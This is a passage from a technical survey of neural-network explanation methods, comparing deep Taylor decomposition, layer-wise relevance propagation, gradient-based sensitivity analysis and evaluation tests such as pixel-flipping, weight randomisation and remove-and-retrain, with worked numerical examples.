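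Montavon and colleagues considered the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps a strength. The networks may rely on similar evidence, but the heatmaps would also look alike if they depended mainly on the picture and only weakly on the network. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the group did not change a network and check whether its heatmaps changed.

They also compared the new rules with the settings from the earlier LRP paper. The best LRP setting varied by network. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but marked too few pixels on GoogLeNet. Deep Taylor decomposition needed no such adjustment, but the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The group could not yet explain why.

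### Where the root points lie

Reviews of LRP later cited its theoretical basis as a reason to trust it. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined that basis in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and concluded that the method violates its own assumptions.

Their first objection is about where the root points lie. A ReLU network's gradient differs from region to region, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, or on that region's edge. If the root lies anywhere else, the error has no limit.

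For a single unit, this causes no trouble. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short version of their paper, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) place the root among the inputs for which the unit is active, at a point where its output is almost zero. This also answers one of Sixt and Landgraf's examples, in which a unit with a negative bias has zero output and zero gradient at the origin, so the origin is not a usable root. The example is a fair criticism of the original paper's remark that the origin can serve as a root for the whole function, but the rules use the nearest root on a line, which is where the unit switches off.

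In a deep network, however, the move that switches off one unit can also switch others on or off. In the worked example, h₂ is active at the input (1, 2) but inactive at the squared-weight root for h₁, (−0.5, 0.5). This does not matter with one hidden layer, because the relevance of h₁ depends only on h₁. With more layers, it also depends on other units through the factor c, which may be quite different at the root. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer does not help, because the permitted region for a root at any layer is no larger than the linear region of the rest of the network above it. The rules do not ensure that the roots stay within this region.

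They tested this on a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and biases of zero or below. For 1,000 random inputs, they calculated the root points under four rules and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. A root with a different gradient must be in another region, and every rule produced some roots like this. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so the move to those roots cannot account for the output.

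The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. But a single counterexample proves that the rules do not guarantee valid roots. Networks with more layers can also have many more regions.

### The freedom to choose a root

The second objection is that the theory does not determine the explanation. Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases. In the first, the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Deep Taylor decomposition then amounts to multiplying the network's gradient by the difference between the input and the root point, which is very close to gradient times input. This would defeat one purpose of the method, which was to be more stable than the gradient.

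In the second case, the root points move with the input, as they do under the rules used in practice. Suppose a unit sends the relevance w(a − ã) to a lower unit with activation a, where ã is the root's value for that activation. To continue to the next layer, we need the derivative of this relevance with respect to a, which is w if ã is fixed but w/2 if ã moves half as fast as a. Someone could therefore control the relevance in the layers below by choosing how the roots move, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that this makes it possible to justify any explanation.

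This is a serious objection to the claim that the theory justifies a particular rule. Each rule in use fixes the direction of the search, so the objection doesn't show that its results are arbitrary, but the reasons for preferring one direction are informal. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Shapley values are the only method that satisfies four stated conditions, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

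Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair the theory. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function might avoid the problem of regions, but they argued that each layer would then add another order of derivatives, and it is unclear how these would behave. They also faulted the theory for being loose enough to permit the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. In their tests, that rule's heatmaps barely changed when it was used to explain a wrong answer instead of the right one.

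*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that roots can lie outside the linear region and uses gradient descent to learn how to choose them, with constraints on the final choice. It reports better explanations for several classifiers. This addresses the first objection more directly than the second, because the designer still decides what counts as a good root. The learned approach is also more complicated than the 2015 method, which needed only a formula for each layer.

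Researchers also still use the framework for newer architectures. *AttnLRP* (2024) uses it to derive rules for the attention layers of transformers, including large language models, and reports more faithful explanations than earlier methods. Those comparisons are better evidence for the new rules than the derivation is, since the same framework could have produced different rules.

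## 2017: the methods side by side on the same prediction

In a 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues presented activation maximisation, sensitivity analysis and the decomposition methods together, and tested several of them on the same networks. The differences are easiest to see in a classifier small enough to work through by hand. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) had already used a weighted sum to contrast sensitivity analysis with decomposition, and the other methods can be added to the same comparison.

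### Five answers for one weighted sum

Suppose a classifier computes the score

s = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

and answers "yes" when the score is above 0. For the input (0, 3, 1), the score is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, so the answer is "yes". The first feature has the largest weight but is absent from this input.

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation with norm 1 | (0.87, 0.22, −0.44) | Which input of this size has the highest score? |
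| Sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives | (16, 1, 4) | Which features affect the score most if they change slightly? |
| Fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.2 | New input (−0.2, 2.8, 1.2), new score −0.4 | Which change of at most 0.2 per feature lowers the score most? |
| Weight times input | (0, 3, −2) | How much does each feature add to the score, compared with a value of zero? |
| Squared-weight rule | (0.76, 0.05, 0.19) | How much of the score does each feature account for, compared with the nearest input that scores zero? |

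Activation maximisation returns the rescaled weights, whatever input the classifier was given. They show that the first feature is the strongest sign of a "yes" and that the third counts against it. If we add an image prior that allows only non-negative values, as for pixel brightness, the best input becomes (0.97, 0.24, 0), and we can no longer tell whether the third feature has no effect or counts against a "yes".

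The squared sensitivities are also the same for every input, because a weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere. They are highest for the first feature, even though it contributed nothing to this score. Samek and colleagues argue that if a feature's value measures how strongly something is present, we should call the feature relevant only if that thing is present and the classifier reacts to it. Weight times input accounts for both. By this measure, the second feature contributed 3 and the third took away 2, which leaves the score of 1.

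The sign step lowers the first two features by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.2. The score falls by 0.2 × (4 + 1 + 2) = 1.4, which changes the answer to "no". More than half of this fall comes from the first feature, which drops below zero. If the features cannot be negative, the same step lowers the score by only 0.6, and the answer stays "yes".

The squared-weight rule from deep Taylor decomposition gives most of the relevance to the first feature, which is absent. The rule's root point, the nearest input with a score of zero, is about (−0.19, 2.95, 1.10), and reaching it mainly requires lowering that feature. Each feature's relevance is its squared sensitivity divided by the sum of all three squares, 21, and multiplied by the score, so the rule here is a rescaled sensitivity analysis. The input (1, 1, 2) also has a score of 1, and the rule gives it the same relevances, although its contributions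 are (4, 1, −4).

This is partly because the example has only one unit. In a network with hidden units, the relevance of each unit depends on the input, so the rule can give different explanations for inputs with the same score. Montavon and colleagues say this dependence distinguishes their rule from older measures that used only the weights. The choice of rule also matters. Their rule for non-negative inputs gives (0, 1, 0) here, because only the second feature makes a positive contribution.

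### One gradient, several uses

Most of these results come from the same list of derivatives. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the score with respect to feature i. If each feature changes by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃

and each term is one feature's share of the change. The methods choose different changes:

- Gradient ascent, which activation maximisation uses, sets δᵢ = ηgᵢ, where η is the step size. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats the step.
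- Sensitivity analysis leaves the input alone, but its squared derivatives are proportional to the shares in one such step, which are ηgᵢ². With η = 0.1, the step would raise the score by 2.1, and the shares would be 1.6, 0.1 and 0.4.
- The fast gradient sign method sets δᵢ = −ε sign(gᵢ) to lower the score, so each share is −ε|gᵢ|. With ε = 0.2, the shares are −0.8, −0.2 and −0.4.
- Gradient times input sets δᵢ = xᵢ, which is the whole change from an input of zeros. The shares are gᵢxᵢ.

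The adversarial step is also closely related to the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues. Let p be the probability of the correct class, so that the explanation vector is ∇p and the usual training loss is J = −log p. By the chain rule,

∇J = −∇p / p

Dividing by p doesn't affect the signs, because p is positive. The fast gradient sign step is therefore

ε sign(∇J) = −ε sign(∇p)

If a logistic function follows the score in the example, p is about 0.73 and the explanation vector is about (0.79, 0.20, −0.39). The loss gradient is about (−1.08, −0.27, 0.54), with the opposite signs. An attacker and a person looking for an explanation can therefore start from the same vector, but the attacker keeps only the signs, while the person looking for an explanation also uses the sizes to see which features matter most.

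Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign step on a logistic regression model that separated handwritten threes from sevens. With ε = 0.25, the step raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They noted that a person would not readily recognise the change as related to the difference between a three and a seven. The step that best exploits the model's weights can therefore be a poor explanation of them.

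Gradient times input extrapolates much further than the other methods, all the way to an input of zero. The extrapolation is exact in a ReLU network without biases. Halving the input to such a network halves every activation, so no unit switches on or off as the input shrinks, and the gradient stays the same.

### Explaining a change or explaining the score

Montavon and colleagues argue that, in a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis explains what would make an image more or less of a car, while decomposition explains what makes it a car. The squared sensitivities add up to the squared norm of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. In the weighted sum, they add up to 21, although the score is 1. Adding 100 to every score would not change the sensitivities.

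Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gave high scores to parts of the empty street, which are not evidence of a scooter. The group explained that adding motorbike-like shapes there would certainly raise the class score. LRP marked only structures that looked like parts of the scooter. Both heatmaps may be correct, but someone who took the sensitivity map as a list of reasons for the prediction would think the network had recognised the scooter by the street.

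Bach and colleagues had another objection, which is that the gradient at the input need not point towards the nearest root point. Take the function

f = x₁ + 3 max(0, x₂ − 1)

At (1, 1.1), f is 1.3 and the gradient is (1, 3), so the second feature appears three times as influential. But lowering it can reduce f by only 0.3, because the ReLU then switches off. The nearest root is (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1.1) mainly in the first feature. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change, but it is a poor guide to how much each feature contributed to the 1.3.

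Both groups therefore presented their methods as alternatives to sensitivity analysis, although later work often classes these methods with it. Ancona and colleagues, for example, discuss the epsilon rule as a gradient-based method. All of these methods can produce heatmaps from one backward pass. The grouping makes sense mathematically, but it can lead readers to treat a map of sensitivities as a map of contributions.

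Because a decomposition divides the score into relevances, we can add them up over a region to find its share of the score, which we can't do with sensitivities. Samek and colleagues did this for 20 classes of photographs, comparing the relevance inside a box around the object with the relevance outside it. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings were much more important for chairs and sofas.

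### The case for the gradient

The gradient has the advantage that it depends only on the function the network computes and doesn't require a reference point or a propagation rule. Contributions depend on which value of each feature we count as zero. Suppose we record the second feature in the weighted sum as its difference from an average of 3. Its value changes from 3 to 0, and the classifier needs a bias of 3 to give the same scores. Weight times input becomes (0, 0, −2), but the gradient is still (4, 1, −2).

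The gradient is also more useful to someone who wants to change the outcome. Suppose the three features are counts of chemical substructures, and "yes" means the compound is likely to cause mutations. The contributions show that the second substructure is the reason for the "yes". A chemist planning a new version of the compound also needs to know that adding a copy of the first substructure would raise the score by 4, and that adding another copy of the third would lower it by 2. The first substructure's contribution is 0, which doesn't show that adding it would raise the score.

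Baehrens and colleagues intended this use. Drug researchers regularly modify promising compounds to improve their properties, and the negative of the explanation vector shows which small changes would lower the probability of the positive class fastest. The vector can also combine changes in several features, whereas some earlier methods measured the effect of only one feature at a time. For real compounds, the chemist would still have to check the prediction for the modified molecule.

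### Continuity

Montavon, Samek and Müller also proposed two tests for comparing explanations. One is continuity: if two inputs are nearly the same, and so are their predictions, their explanations should be nearly the same too. They measured violations by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the explanation, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs.

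Their example was max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two non-negative numbers, computed by a small ReLU network:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

f = max(0, 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃)

At (1, 0.99), the squared derivatives are (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1) they are (0, 1). The explanation reverses although the inputs are almost identical, and the ratio is about 141. The ratio grows without limit as such pairs get closer to the line x₁ = x₂. Gradient times input jumps in the same way. Deep Taylor decomposition gives relevances of about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). Its ratio is about 1.41, and no other pair gives a higher one.

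Montavon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They moved an image of a 2 from left to right in small steps and added up the relevance in each quarter of the picture. The network's output changed relatively little, but the explanations from sensitivity analysis and gradient times input varied strongly. Only the explanations from deep Taylor decomposition changed fairly smoothly.

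Sudden changes make an explanation hard to use, since a user can't know whether a slightly different photograph would have produced a very different heatmap. But continuity is a weak test of faithfulness, because dividing the score equally among all the features passes it whatever the network does. The jump in the gradient is also accurate, because small changes to the input affect the maximum only through x₁ on one side of the line and only through x₂ on the other.

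The smoother explanation also has a drawback, because it depends on how the network computes the function. For non-negative inputs, max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) also equals the larger of the two numbers. At (2, 1), the same deep Taylor rule gives (1.5, 0.5) for the first network and (1, 1) for this one, while the gradient is (1, 0) for both.

### Pixel-flipping

The other test is selectivity, which checks whether the features with the highest relevance have the largest effect on the output. It uses Bach and colleagues' pixel-flipping test, which removes features in order of relevance and plots the output after each step. If the output falls steeply, leaving a small area under the curve, the explanation ranked influential features first. In the 2017 version, the group repeatedly blackened the 4 by 4 patch with the highest relevance. In their plotted example, the output fell faster with deep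 Taylor decomposition than with sensitivity analysis or gradient times input.

We can run the test on the weighted sum by setting features to zero. If we remove them in order of their contributions, the score falls from 1 to −2, stays there, and then rises to 0. If we remove them in order of sensitivity, the first removal has no effect because that feature is already zero, and the second raises the score to 3 because it removes evidence against the class. Sensitivity analysis does badly on this test even though every derivative is correct.

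A different test would reverse the result, because each method does best on a test that resembles the question it was designed to answer. Suppose we change one feature at a time by 0.1, in the direction that lowers the score. If we take the features in order of sensitivity, the total fall after each step is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. If we take them in order of contribution, it is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7.

The replacement value matters too. If removing a feature means setting it to 2 instead of 0, the most damaging single feature to remove is the third, which has the lowest contribution. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends on how features are removed and advised keeping the altered images as close as possible to real data. Later critics questioned whether a network's reaction to partly erased images is a fair test.

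### The larger study of pixel-flipping

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), the largest of these early comparisons, compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, MIT Places and SUN397. They used other researchers' networks without retraining them. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes.

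For each image, they ranked square regions of 9 by 9 pixels by their scores in the heatmap. They then replaced the pixels in the 100 highest-ranked regions with random values, one region at a time, which altered 15.7% of the image. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated this ten times. Their measure was the average fall in the class score:

AOPC = average over images of [sum of (f₀ − fₖ) for k = 0 to L] / (L + 1)

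Here f₀ is the original score, fₖ is the score after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Its epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule, although the group had not tuned either. Deconvolution came next and was clearly better than a random ranking. The gaps were largest on ImageNet, where many photographs show a distinct object. In cluttered scenes, evidence is spread over most of the picture, so even random replacements remove some of it.

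Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random ranking on SUN397, but on MIT Places it was clearly better than random, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues suggested that the SUN397 photographs differ from those the network was trained on, which makes its derivatives unreliable for them. That may be right, but sensitivity analysis can do worse than random even when the gradient is exact. In the weighted sum, if removing features means setting them to zero, the AOPC is 1.75 for ranking by contribution, 0.5 on average for a random order, and −0.25 for ranking by sensitivity.

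The group also explained why their result is compatible with the gradient being very effective for creating adversarial examples. An adversarial attack changes the whole image in one carefully chosen direction. The test instead replaces small regions with arbitrary values and counts a region as important if almost any replacement lowers the score. A derivative contains little information about the effect of such a large change.

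As a second measure, they compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap marks only what is relevant and contains little noise. Saved as PNG images, the LRP heatmaps averaged about 154 kilobytes, compared with 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity analysis. This supports the impression that LRP heatmaps are cleaner, but a small file is not evidence of faithfulness, since a heatmap with a single dot in the same place for every photograph would be even smaller.

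In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, they measured AOPC at several stages of training and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They suggested that AOPC might help assess a network without labelled test images. AOPC therefore reflects the quality of both the network and the explanation method, so comparisons between methods are fair only on the same network.

### Who ran the tests

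Most of these tests came from LRP's developers. The 2015 study's five authors and the 2017 tutorial's three had all helped write the original LRP paper. The 2015 study argues that the test does not favour LRP, because the test does not check whether the relevances add up to the score. It considers the set-up slightly unfavourable to LRP, because LRP treats an output of zero as complete uncertainty, and zero does not mean that in a network with many classes.

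This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the test favours LRP by construction, and it helps that the group used other people's networks and untuned settings. But the test measures the effect of removing information, which is closer to the aim of a decomposition than to that of sensitivity analysis. The result therefore supports using LRP to find the regions a prediction depends on, but is weaker evidence that LRP gives better explanations in general.

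The 2017 tutorial also recommends using pixel-flipping to choose among LRP rules when the standard ones give unsatisfactory heatmaps. This is practical, but a rule chosen this way will tend to score well on pixel-flipping, so its score is no longer independent evidence for the rule.

### The six approaches compared

The table below compares the six lines of work. All of them also require a trained model.

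| Approach | Input needed | Output | Question answered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | A unit or class, and a limit on the size of the input | A synthetic input | What excites this unit most? | It does not explain a given prediction, and the search may stop at one of several peaks |
| Sensitivity analysis | One example | A derivative for each feature, often squared | Which small changes would affect the output most? | It does not divide up the score, and it fails where the output is flat |
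| Adversarial examples | One example, its label and a limit on the change | A slightly altered example | Which small change makes the model wrong? | They reveal a weakness, but not what supported the original answer |
| Fooling images and generator-based synthesis | A unit or class, and an image encoding or generator | A meaningless or realistic synthetic image | What will the network accept as this class, or what would a realistic preferred input look like? | The encoding or generator shapes the result |
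| Layer-wise relevance propagation | One example, the network's weights and activations, and a rule | Positive and negative relevances that roughly add up to the score | How much did each feature contribute? | Different rules give different answers |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | One example, the weights and activations, and the range of possible inputs | Relevances that are never negative | How much of the score does each feature account for, relative to chosen root points? | It cannot show evidence against a class, and the root points may be invalid in deep networks |

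## 2017 to 2026: do heatmaps explain individual predictions?

The best evidence for the usefulness of heatmaps is a fault they exposed in an image classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, which is related to the bag-of-words models that Bach and colleagues had applied LRP to. The other was a deep convolutional network. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%, so the test results did not show that they worked differently.

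In the LRP heatmaps, most of the relevance for the deep network was on the horse and its rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier it was often in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. The group found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. Researchers had used these images as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

The group then edited some pictures to check the explanation. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. They also added a tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they test the classifier directly, without relying on LRP being right.

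Such models are now often called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The tag was easy to recognise as a fault, and the Fisher vector classifier has only a few processing steps. In the same study, the group also found a fault in the deep network. To avoid inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one, they shrank them to a common size and used a clustering program to group similar ones. One cluster of aeroplane heatmaps showed relevance along the borders of the image. The group had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. The network had learned to use these strips, and padding the images differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

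They also compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on networks that play the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces behind the wall. As the networks learned this strategy, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel, but the gradient maps from sensitivity analysis never marked it. The gradient maps also highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. The group's explanation is that the gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most.

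These successes show that heatmaps can lead researchers to real faults, but not how often heatmaps are wrong. That is harder to measure because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with random numbers, starting with the top layer and continuing block by block down to the input. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same photograph. Randomising the weights destroys the network's ability to classify, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot be explaining its predictions.

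The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which works like ordinary backpropagation but also blocks the backward signal wherever it is negative, hardly did. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the group had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs of the pixel values changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed this change.

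The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input, so even a random gradient produces a picture of an MNIST digit. The group did not test LRP, but the same warning applies to its basic rule.

In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, but gradient times input still showed the digits, with different signs.

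Later studies found that the outcome depends on details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that how the weights are randomised also matters, although all the tested methods that leave the gradient computation unmodified responded to the randomisation.

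Binder, Weber and colleagues gave the most detailed reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They objected to using the test to rank methods, for two reasons.

One is that noise scores well. Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity partly with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical pictures. It contains the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

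where A and B are matching patches of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returns random pixels therefore gets an almost perfect score, and raw gradients in deep networks are noisy.

The other is that randomising the top of a network should not change everything. If the lower layers do not respond to a plain lake surface, no later layer can either, whatever its weights, so a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give it a positive total contribution. The weaker group then has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In some networks, skip connections also carry activations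 past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.

They then replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This almost reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Five of the six researchers had helped develop LRP, and their preferred test is a form of pixel-flipping, which suits decomposition methods. Even so, their objection to ranking methods by randomisation is sound. They accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does, and recommend the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check.

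### Rules that lose track of the class

Some LRP rules also have trouble with the yes-or-no version. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that many methods with modified backward rules barely respond to a network's later layers, and explained why. Sixt and Landgraf later criticised the root points of deep Taylor decomposition.

Consider the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below, and no share is negative. Suppose that a layer has two units. One sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the other sends 40% and 60%. For simplicity, let every layer use these same shares. Now compare two explanations, one that starts with all the relevance on the first unit and one that starts with all of it on the second:

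| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The difference shrinks to 30% of its size in each layer. After five layers it is about 0.002, so the two heatmaps are practically identical even though they explain different outputs. Passing relevance through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. The final layers, which decide the class, can then only change the overall brightness of the heatmap.

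Negative shares can prevent this. In the worked example from the section on LRP, h₁ passes on its relevance in shares of 1/3 and 2/3, and h₂ in shares of 3 and −2. Repeating those shares in every layer would multiply the difference between two explanations by about 2.7 each time. This preserves information about the class but also amplifies small differences, which fits the noisy heatmaps that the basic rule produces.

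Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images each for a small CIFAR-10 network and two deep ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They placed random relevance values at the top of the network, passed them down, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For most of the modified methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The results also converged under the common setting α = 2, β = 1. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable under α = 1, β = 0.

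The basic LRP rule avoided the problem, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient times input. The setting α = 5, β = 4 partly avoided it on VGG-16, but large values of α and β gave noisy heatmaps. Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers also helped on VGG-16. The class could then change how bright each area was, but not the fine detail within it. This combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50.

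The group also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code for guided backpropagation. The method's heatmaps do change when the early layers are randomised, but they still don't change when only the last layer is randomised.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a network chose one class instead of another, but it matters less for finding out which parts of the picture the network uses at all. Lapuschkin and co-workers had found the aeroplane padding with α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that converge. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets such heatmaps as representing the input information used in the decision, not as scores for individual inputs. It also notes that these methods have detected spurious correlations.

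Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because images in the standard datasets usually contain only one kind of object. If a photograph shows only a cat, a heatmap of the cat looks right whether or not the method responds to the class.

### Shifting the inputs

The result of gradient times input also depends on which numbers represent black and white. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) with a network trained on MNIST digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights, but they adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the subtraction, so the two networks gave identical outputs for every digit. Both were 98.3% accurate.

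Such a shift changes the contributions but not the gradient, as in the weighted sum from the previous section. It can also reverse a contribution's sign. For example, a pixel of 0.6 with a weight of 2 contributes 1.2 before the shift and −0.8 after it, so it appears to oppose the output.

In the experiment, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP's basic rule did not. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because the baseline shifted along with the data, but failed with an all-zero baseline. Whether deep Taylor decomposition passed also depended on the root point. Its pixel rule, which the group did not test, would pass too, since it compares each pixel with the lowest or highest value it can take.

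Kindermans and colleagues proposed that an explanation should respond to such a change only if the model does. This requirement is reasonable for an automatic tool, but a user who chooses a different reference value is asking a different question. A user can avoid the error in this experiment by choosing a meaningful reference, such as black, and expressing it in the same units as the data. The basic LRP rule has no setting for the reference, so its reference is whatever the data encode as zero.

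### Removing pixels and retraining

Pixel-flipping has its own weakness, since a network may fail on partly erased photographs simply because it was not trained on any. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

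They therefore proposed ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their average accuracy.
4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Removing the pixels that a good heatmap ranks highest should lower the accuracy more than removing random pixels does. On ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance. The group did not test LRP or deep Taylor decomposition and warned against applying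 its results to other methods.

The gradient maps may still have been right about the original network, despite these results. Suppose two features are always equal, and a classifier uses only the first. A perfect explanation would rank the first feature highest. If we remove that feature and retrain, the new classifier uses the second and is just as accurate, so the perfect explanation appears worthless. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so removing the scattered pixels marked by a heatmap leaves copies of the information beside them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundancy can hide the effect of a removal, and partly for this reason they tested removing several different percentages of the pixels. They also observed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

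Two later papers support this reading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test called ROAD favour blurry heatmaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network clues. For example, if the removed pixels exactly cover a cat, the network can use the shape of the hole to recognise the cat. ROAR is therefore more useful for finding where a dataset's information lies than for explaining what one network did with one photograph.

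### Adding the same function to every score

Some limits follow from mathematics and hold however good the experiments are. One is Srinivas and Fleuret's result about class scores, which has a short proof. Suppose a classifier has two scores, s₁ and s₂, and we add some function of the input, g, to both. The probability of the first class becomes

exp(s₁ + g) / (exp(s₁ + g) + exp(s₂ + g))

Since exp(s₁ + g) equals exp(s₁) × exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so does the training loss. But the gradient of the first score changes from ∇s₁ to ∇s₁ + ∇g, where g can be any smooth function.

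So a heatmap can change greatly while the prediction stays the same. Training alone cannot rule this out, because the loss is identical for both versions. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own as a description of how the network separates the classes.

The result applies to the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, and to images generated to maximise a class score. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) extends it to LRP when LRP starts from a class score. Baehrens and colleagues' explanation vectors are unaffected because they use probabilities, and fast gradient sign attacks are unaffected because they use the loss.

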